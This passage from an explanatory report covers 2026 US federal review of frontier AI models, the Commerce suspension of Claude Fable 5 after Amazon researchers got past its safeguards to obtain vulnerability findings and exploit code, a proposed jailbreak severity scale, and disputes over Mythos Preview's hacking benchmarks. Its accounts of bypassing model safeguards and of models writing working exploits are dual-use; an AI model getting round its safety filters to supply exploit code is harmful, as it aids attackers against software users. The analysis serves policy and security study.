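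During the preview, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced the release that night. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman says the company made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and calls the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

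The delay may have been worthwhile if CAISI's tests led to better safeguards. But CAISI's public reports were on hold, so outsiders had no government account of what the tests found or which changes satisfied officials. The sequence also differed from the one in the executive order. Officials had previewed the model before the launch, but the delay that mattered to OpenAI came after trusted partners already had access, a period for which the order sets no time limit.

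### A finished framework that stayed secret

The agencies met their August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was complete. But the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

After officials met large technology companies on August 4, it emerged that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption would spare small developers a review they might struggle to afford. It is harder to justify on security grounds if an open model becomes good at hacking, because nobody can recall published weights. A lower-cost model could still be good at hacking, so the exemption would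 be safest if the NSA still checked that the exempt models were weak.

Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from Protect Democracy. A coalition from the left and the right also called for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that only the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the basic facts that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

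### US testers before British ones

Conner's question about foreign governments had a practical basis. In September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

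The policy has a plausible security rationale, since US officials can learn of any dangerous new ability before the model or details of its weaknesses reach another government, even a friendly one. But UK AISI has usually tested models before release. If the American review lasts until launch day, UK AISI can test only the public version, with the safeguards on.

The harm extends beyond Britain because UK AISI publishes much of its work. Putting British testers second while CAISI's reports are on hold makes it more likely that a powerful model will reach the public without any published government evaluation.

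### Which later models went through review?

The evidence about models after GPT-5.6 is much weaker, and most of it is indirect.

| Model | Evidence of federal review before release |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | CAISI tested it, and OpenAI limited access at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 | The White House reportedly asked that US agencies test them before UK AISI did |
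| GPT-6 Astra | Only the official's general statement about "every new frontier model" |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The same general statement, and an earlier promise by Anthropic |

The request makes a US review of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 likely, but it doesn't establish that agencies finished testing before the launch or that the results changed anything. Anthropic made its promise in *Redeploying Fable 5*, written after the government lifted export controls that had forced the company to withdraw that model. Anthropic said it was strengthening its work with the government on "new pre-release testing". A review of Fable 5.2 is therefore plausible but not confirmed.

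None of this evidence shows that the NSA formally designated any of these models as a covered frontier model. CAISI could have tested them under its own agreements, outside the executive order's framework. The difference matters to a customer or a member of Congress because the NSA's benchmark covers only hacking, while CAISI can also examine biological and other risks.

### Is this licensing?

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had approved GPT-5.6 for release: "No such permission is required or granted". The official said decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", and cited the executive order's clause on licensing.

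The official's description of the order is mostly right. OpenAI would not have broken the order by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, and the order contains no penalty for refusing a review. De Mooy adds that an executive order can't create a new licensing system unless it enforces powers that Congress has already granted. But the official went too far in saying that the order bars mandatory licensing. The order says only that Section 3 doesn't authorise such licensing, which leaves the government free to restrict a model under another law.

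Critics argue that this other law makes the requests hard to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, notes that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. OpenAI accepted a restricted launch two weeks later. Conner argues that the controls were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that the government now performs the main functions of a licensing body by setting standards, deciding who gets early access and influencing when the public can use a model. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, called it an "informal" one.

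The argument depends on whether OpenAI had a realistic choice. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. OpenAI also described its participation as voluntary. But after its main rival lost two products, it replaced an open launch with a restricted one that it publicly disliked. Lutnick reportedly wanted the model "approved". For those 13 days, the arrangement worked much like a licence, even if no law required one. How far that holds for later models depends on what would happen to a company that refused, which the GPT-5.6 release doesn't show because OpenAI agreed.

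An informal system can also give a company less protection than a formal licence would. A licensing law would normally state the criteria, set a deadline and let the applicant appeal. The GPT-5.6 restriction had no public criteria, deadline or appeal process. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the executive order relies on broad discretion and avoids the ordinary rulemaking process. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that officials were deciding "who's in and who's out" without a law, process or oversight. In Conner's hypothetical example, an administration secretly accepts one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and turns down the other's.

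De Mooy proposes several limits to reduce this risk. A review would have a maximum length, and the company could release its model when time ran out unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Each review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal. She also wants published criteria for trusted partners, and she counted about 100 such partners in August. These limits would protect the businesses that depend on a model as well as its developer, since a hospital or bank can lose a service overnight when officials restrict the model behind it.

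Other critics think the process is too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order creates the structure of a workable system but does not make it mandatory. A careless developer, whose model may most need review, can decline it. This criticism is compatible with that of Conner, who accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model but wants Congress to grant it, with disclosure, court review and the possibility of a congressional override.

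### Should the threshold be secret?

A threshold can be public while the tests that measure it stay secret, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for the tests. If developers knew the tasks, they could train a model on them and inflate its score. Some tasks might also use unfixed flaws in real software. De Mooy, who criticises the framework's secrecy, agrees that some technical detail should stay classified.

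The government also has reasons to keep the threshold itself secret. A developer that knew the exact score might adjust its model, or put less effort into testing, to score just below it. Foreign governments could learn from a published threshold which abilities US agencies consider dangerous. Officials could also raise or lower a secret threshold quickly as attackers and defenders improve, without a public argument each time. But secrecy would also let them apply different standards to two companies without outsiders noticing.

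This uncertainty mainly hurts developers trying to plan. Heron's developer knows the model's score but can't tell whether the NSA would count the model as covered. It might schedule a launch and then face a month's delay, or submit a model that didn't need review. The executive order partly addresses this by letting developers ask the government whether a model is covered while it is still in development. That works better for a company with regular contacts in Washington than for a small one without them.

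Secrecy can also keep a company's own staff from knowing the rules they work under, which makes it harder for engineers to warn managers that a model is approaching the threshold. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* called the decision to classify the details "egregious", partly because most employees at AI companies don't have security clearances.

De Mooy proposes a compromise in which the government publishes the trigger for review but classifies the tests. US export rules have long worked this way. For example, they state the encryption key length at which controls apply, while the government keeps its methods for assessing a product secret. A similar rule for AI could name the hacking abilities that lead to a review, or use an amount of training computation as a first screen.

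Neither option is as precise as a key length. Developers can keep the computation used in training just under a threshold, and better methods let them build a more capable model with the same computation. A description of an ability can be as vague as company thresholds that use words such as "meaningfully". Even so, a vague public description would give Heron's developer some warning. If the description required review for any model that can take over a company network without human help, four successes in ten would be a clear reason to call the government, whatever exact score the NSA uses.

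The government could publish some facts about its reviews whatever threshold it uses. De Mooy suggests yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. Attackers would learn very little from the yearly figures, but Congress could use them to see whether reviews regularly ran past 30 days.

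## Why did the US government suspend access to Claude Fable 5, and what did the evidence show?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The day before the order, officials had heard that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later without publishing a technical account of the danger, so most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that the bypass was minor.

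### The 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Like the later 5.2 versions, the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations doing defensive security work. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had initially considered the model too dangerous to release.

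Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found the bypass within two days of the launch. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on June 11 during a scheduled White House call about something else. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports instead that Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express his concern.

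The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

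On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" and to foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5, which makes sense if officials trusted the choice of users more than the filters. The next day, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed.

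Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him on "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who shouldn't have it. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

### The is-informed letter

Commerce used an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a specified export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese customers that may be involved in weapons programmes.

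Those letters usually concern a physical product and particular customers, but Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered access to an online service by any "foreign person", wherever located. In export law, that term means foreign companies and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

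The rule applied to foreigners, but the models went offline for Americans too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, since a French engineer working in Chicago is also a foreign person. The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such controls can shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

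Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

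The regulation is an awkward fit for Lutnick's worldwide ban, which treated a Canadian accountant and a Chinese intelligence officer alike. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns listed countries and that Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

Commerce also had to assume that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or code. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which Commerce said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests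 that many members thought Commerce lacked that power.

Commerce has two possible replies. First, rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training on large numbers of its answers, so access may give away part of the technology. Second, Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technical information. The second reply is plausible, but it supports blocking dangerous answers more than blocking every foreign user. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court on June 23 to cancel the order.

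### What officials said and what Anthropic inferred

Anthropic had to guess why the government had acted. The company published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the night of the order, writing that its "understanding" was that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It said that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

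David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, supported much of that guess the next day. According to Sacks, whose account is summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is not an official finding.

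A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Both sides may be describing the same conversations, in which Anthropic argued that the problem was too small to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. An administration official replied the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

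The clearest on-the-record explanation came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau. He told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the danger of letting the model spread and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, Kessler said the job belonged to another part of the department, CAISI. He didn't describe any test result. He confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications.

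Unnamed officials gave other reasons. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

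A worry about Chinese access would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already chosen individually. Amazon's finding doesn't explain this, because the researchers bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5. Officials may have included Mythos 5 because it is the same underlying model. But if they were mainly worried about who was using the model, a better filter on Fable 5 would not have solved the problem.

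Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned in CyberScoop whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier dispute. The public record can't establish the motive, but it allows some assessment of whether the technical evidence justified the order.

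### What Amazon found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to less capable models. It reported that many of them, including its Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual.

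Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Moussouris's opinion is more useful evidence because she had seen the report, though she also signed an open letter calling for Fable 5's return.

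Anthropic called the finding routine, but that description is less convincing for the exploit code than for the vulnerabilities. In its published list of what Fable 5's filters should stop, Anthropic put "exploit development" in a high-risk category that it intended to block, and put finding flaws that other models can already find in a low-risk one. On a plain reading, the exploit code belonged in the high-risk category even if a small model could have written it. Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, mentioned only the identification of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

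### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a modified version. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Whether a success is dangerous depends on what the model then provides, so the 99% figure can't settle the argument about severity.

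The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many, but even a small error rate can block a lot of them. Suppose users make a million coding requests a day, 100 of them use Amazon's technique, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would stop about 99 of those 100 requests and roughly 10,000 harmless ones. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead, so users more often get a worse answer than no answer. Moussouris argues that such filters hurt defenders, because software flaws remain when a model becomes worse at finding them.

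Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's specialists thought highly of safeguards that officials had considered too weak to leave in place. But CAISI's public reports were on hold, so readers have only Anthropic's summary and can't see what CAISI tested, how long it spent, or what reservations it had.

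### Any bypass as a warning

Sacks and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same finding. Sacks treated it as a warning about all the safeguards on a dangerous model. He argued that the underlying model is unusually good at hacking, that the bypass showed its safeguards can fail, and that a small failure makes a serious one more likely. By this reasoning, the government should restrict access until the developer has fixed the safeguards.

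Anthropic agrees with the first premise, saying that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The second premise is also true, but a failure can be minor. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A user who gets an answer within that margin has bypassed the filter, but hasn't necessarily come close to the abilities it is meant to restrict.

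The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which in turn depends on how common small bypasses are. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model's safeguards have a serious hole, and that testers find small bypasses in 95% of models with such a hole. If testers also find them in 90% of models without a serious hole, finding a small bypass raises the chance of a serious hole only from 10% to 10.5%. If testers find them in just 20% of models without a serious hole, the chance rises to about 35%.

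The available evidence is closer to the first case. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, agrees that all models are vulnerable in principle. The paper also mentions a more worrying result from Fable 5's model card, where Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. This supports the warning argument better than Amazon's finding does, because agents can carry out many steps of an attack. But Anthropic published the result with the model, so it can't explain why officials changed their minds three days later.

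Anthropic objected that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. This is a strong objection to a rule covering every model, but an administration official told Axios that the government was concerned only with models at or above the level of Mythos. A rule limited to those models would spare most developers, and the restriction of GPT-5.6 two weeks later was roughly consistent with it. But if any bypass were enough to trigger the rule, a top model would still be almost impossible to sell.

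A short suspension is easier to justify. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the cautious approach as stopping the transfer first and judging the technical merits later. Under the cost rule discussed earlier, a brief pause needs less evidence than a long one because it does less harm, and releasing Mythos-level hacking abilities could do very great harm. That reasoning could justify a few days of testing, but it gets weaker with each further day in which officials could have tested the bypass and either found something serious or restored access.

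### Counting only what the bypass added

Anthropic argues that a bypass matters only if it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Weaker models could produce everything in Amazon's report, so by this argument the bypass added nothing and the government had no reason to withdraw Fable 5.

The general principle is sound and resembles how uplift studies compare a model with other available tools. Anthropic's comparison is also easy to check, since anyone with Amazon's report could give the same problems to the named models. But Anthropic didn't say how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance it received. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts is much less useful to a criminal than one that finds it every time. Testers can also make a weak model look capable by pointing it at the right part of the code.

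A larger gap is that Amazon's examples show only the minimum the bypass could do. The researchers may have tried it on fairly easy flaws. If it would also have worked on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, the weaker models' success on the easy ones would not show that the bypass was harmless. Anthropic said the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but its published comparison covers only the problems in the report.

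The argument also permits more as models improve. Each release raises the capability already available to attackers, so the next bypass adds less. A regulator that considered only what each bypass adds might never object, even as the tools available to criminals became far more dangerous.

### A test that could settle it

Testers could resolve most of this disagreement with a set of unpublished software flaws, ranging from easy to extremely hard. They would give it to Mythos 5, to the best widely available model, and to Fable 5 with the bypass. Mythos 5 would be a positive control, confirming that the set included flaws hard enough to reveal its special abilities.

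Suppose Mythos 5 finds 60 of 100 flaws and the widely available model finds 20. If the bypassed Fable 5 finds 22, Anthropic is right that the technique adds very little, but if it finds 55, Sacks is right that the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has failed. Testers could repeat the test with variations of the technique to learn whether the problem was an isolated gap.

Two other kinds of evidence would help. One is signs that real attackers had used the technique, which Anthropic could search for because it required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. The other is a record of how often narrow jailbreaks led to broad ones in past models. The warning argument depends most on that frequency.

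CAISI had the expertise to run the main test and may have done so. Without CAISI's results, the public evidence favours Anthropic's interpretation of this finding, but it doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards would have stopped a more determined attacker.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational only), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below.

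Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores to get a provisional level. They can't lower that level, but they can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for example when the model reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. If the jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's examples of jailbreak ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a simple attack example of the sort found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, before it became public in December 2021 would have scored highly, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner already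 detects the flaw.

The table applies the criteria to the June finding under each side's view of the facts.

| Criterion | If weaker models could do the same | If the bypass opened Mythos 5's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero | At or near the maximum of 4 |
| Breadth: how many kinds of target or attack it works on | Above zero if the flaws were of several types | High |
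| Ease of weaponisation: how little effort an attack then takes | Fairly high, since Anthropic called the technique relatively simple | Fairly high |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique | Zero if only a trusted reporter knew it, higher if others had found it | The same |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The scale therefore turns most of the disagreement between Sacks and Anthropic into a question about capability gain, without resolving it. This is an improvement because testers can measure capability gain. But the rule that a zero ends the scoring builds Anthropic's argument into the scale. A technique that was easy, widely known and able to produce exploit code would still be CJS-0 if other models could write the same code. The scale has no criterion for Sacks's concern that a small failure may be an early sign of a large one.

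### Developers writing their own standard

Anthropic released the draft standard within days of regaining permission to sell Fable 5. The draft would probably give the lowest possible rating to the finding that led to the 18-day halt in sales. The companies helping to write it also sell AI models or host them for customers, so they all benefit from a standard under which jailbreaks of their own models can look harmless by comparison with a rival's model.

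The criteria in Anthropic's draft hold up fairly well, though the draft still deserves close examination. CNAS published an independent proposal on June 26, before Anthropic announced its own. Three of CNAS's four criteria are similar to Anthropic's: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain the technique. CNAS would also treat abilities that are already available elsewhere as less severe. Its fourth criterion, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long agent tasks. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for depth, a significant omission given what UK AISI found.

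The proposals differ more over who does the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models across the industry and judge their severity. Under Anthropic's plan, the company would use the scale to decide how strongly to respond. The rule that assessors can only raise a score offers little protection if the developer decides that the capability gain was zero. Developers know their own safeguards best, so it would be sensible for them to propose a score and for CAISI to check it.

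Outsiders can also challenge a score if they are free to publish their findings. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* notes that Anthropic's new reporting programme for Fable 5 lets anyone submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing, and report it to other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay researchers and covers only hacking. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

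Even an independent score would have no legal effect under the terms on which Commerce lifted the controls. Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. According to Spencer Fane, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments, and it set no criteria and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Commerce could therefore suspend access again over a jailbreak rated CJS-1 and leave access in place after one rated CJS-4.

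## Which other results have been misread or disputed?

In April 2026, critics of Anthropic argued that much weaker models could find the same software flaws as the company's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Two months later, Anthropic made a similar argument to defend Fable 5. The April dispute is one of several in which people accepted a test's numbers but disagreed about what to conclude from them.

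### What the Mythos Preview tests measured

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported on the model's skill at finding flaws and at exploiting them in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Exploiting a flaw means writing code that turns it into a working attack.

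Mythos Preview's clearest gains were in exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to attack Firefox's JavaScript engine through flaws that Mozilla had since fixed, and the model produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They also ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 did not take full control of any.

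Anthropic's claims about finding software flaws were harder to check. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic kept most of the details secret. It published digital fingerprints of some findings, which it can use later to prove that it had them in April. Contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. Anthropic sends reviewers the flaws it considers most severe, so agreement might be lower for the rest.

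UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provided independent evidence. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. On its own, three in ten against none in ten is fairly weak evidence. If the two models were equally good and finished three of their 20 attempts between them, all three would belong to Mythos Preview about 11% of the time. The case became stronger when a newer version of the model finished six of ten, as reported in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

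### Could small models find the same flaws?

The best-known challenge came from Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight inexpensive models a function from the FreeBSD operating system containing one of Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight found it, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of the eight models he tried on it worked out the whole problem.

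Some readers took this as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated, and The Decoder reported the result under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sceptics cited Fort's work widely, and the security expert Bruce Schneier and the commentator Gary Marcus both quoted it. But Fort had written that his experiments didn't demonstrate that open models could discover the flaw and turn it into an attack on their own.

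Fort had already done part of the work by selecting the function, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. Anthropic ran it about 1,000 times on OpenBSD for a total of just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Fort's original FreeBSD test also lacked a negative control, sound code that the models should not have flagged. A program that called every function vulnerable would have scored eight out of eight. After a reader pointed this out, Fort gave six models both the flawed function and the repaired one, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 trials of the flawed function, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials of the repaired one.

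False alarms matter because someone has to check them. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce about 510 warnings. At the two-thirds false-alarm rate in Fort's follow-up, it would produce about 6,670. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the follow-up used repaired functions, which closely resemble flawed ones.

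*Needles and haystacks*, by Semgrep, another code-security company, describes a counter-experiment. When Semgrep gave existing models the whole file, none found the vulnerability, and when it gave them only the function, none found it reliably. They found it reliably only when given a precise description of how the flaw worked, which Semgrep said AISLE had supplied.

AISLE replied by building a simple scanner that searches a whole codebase without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using small models, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. These results answer the objection about isolated code well. They show that small models can find some serious flaws when a well-designed system directs them, but not that they can match Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

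### How large was the advance?

The research organisation Epoch AI resolved much of the argument in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by treating the two skills separately. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval of three to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

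Epoch AI also explained why some people had thought the two models were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum, which left little room to show a difference.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. If organisations tripled their spending on the search, they might have found far more flaws with an older model too. To find out how much of the increase came from the newer model, someone would have to give Opus 4.6 the same budget on the same code.

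Mythos Preview's results on curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, support the sceptics. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl was a hard test, as its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

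UK AISI later provided a more useful baseline for open models. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 and the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was tested, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking exercises. Opus 4.6 managed only two Firefox exploits, so even in June the best open model was probably well behind Mythos Preview at exploitation.

### What officials did with the results

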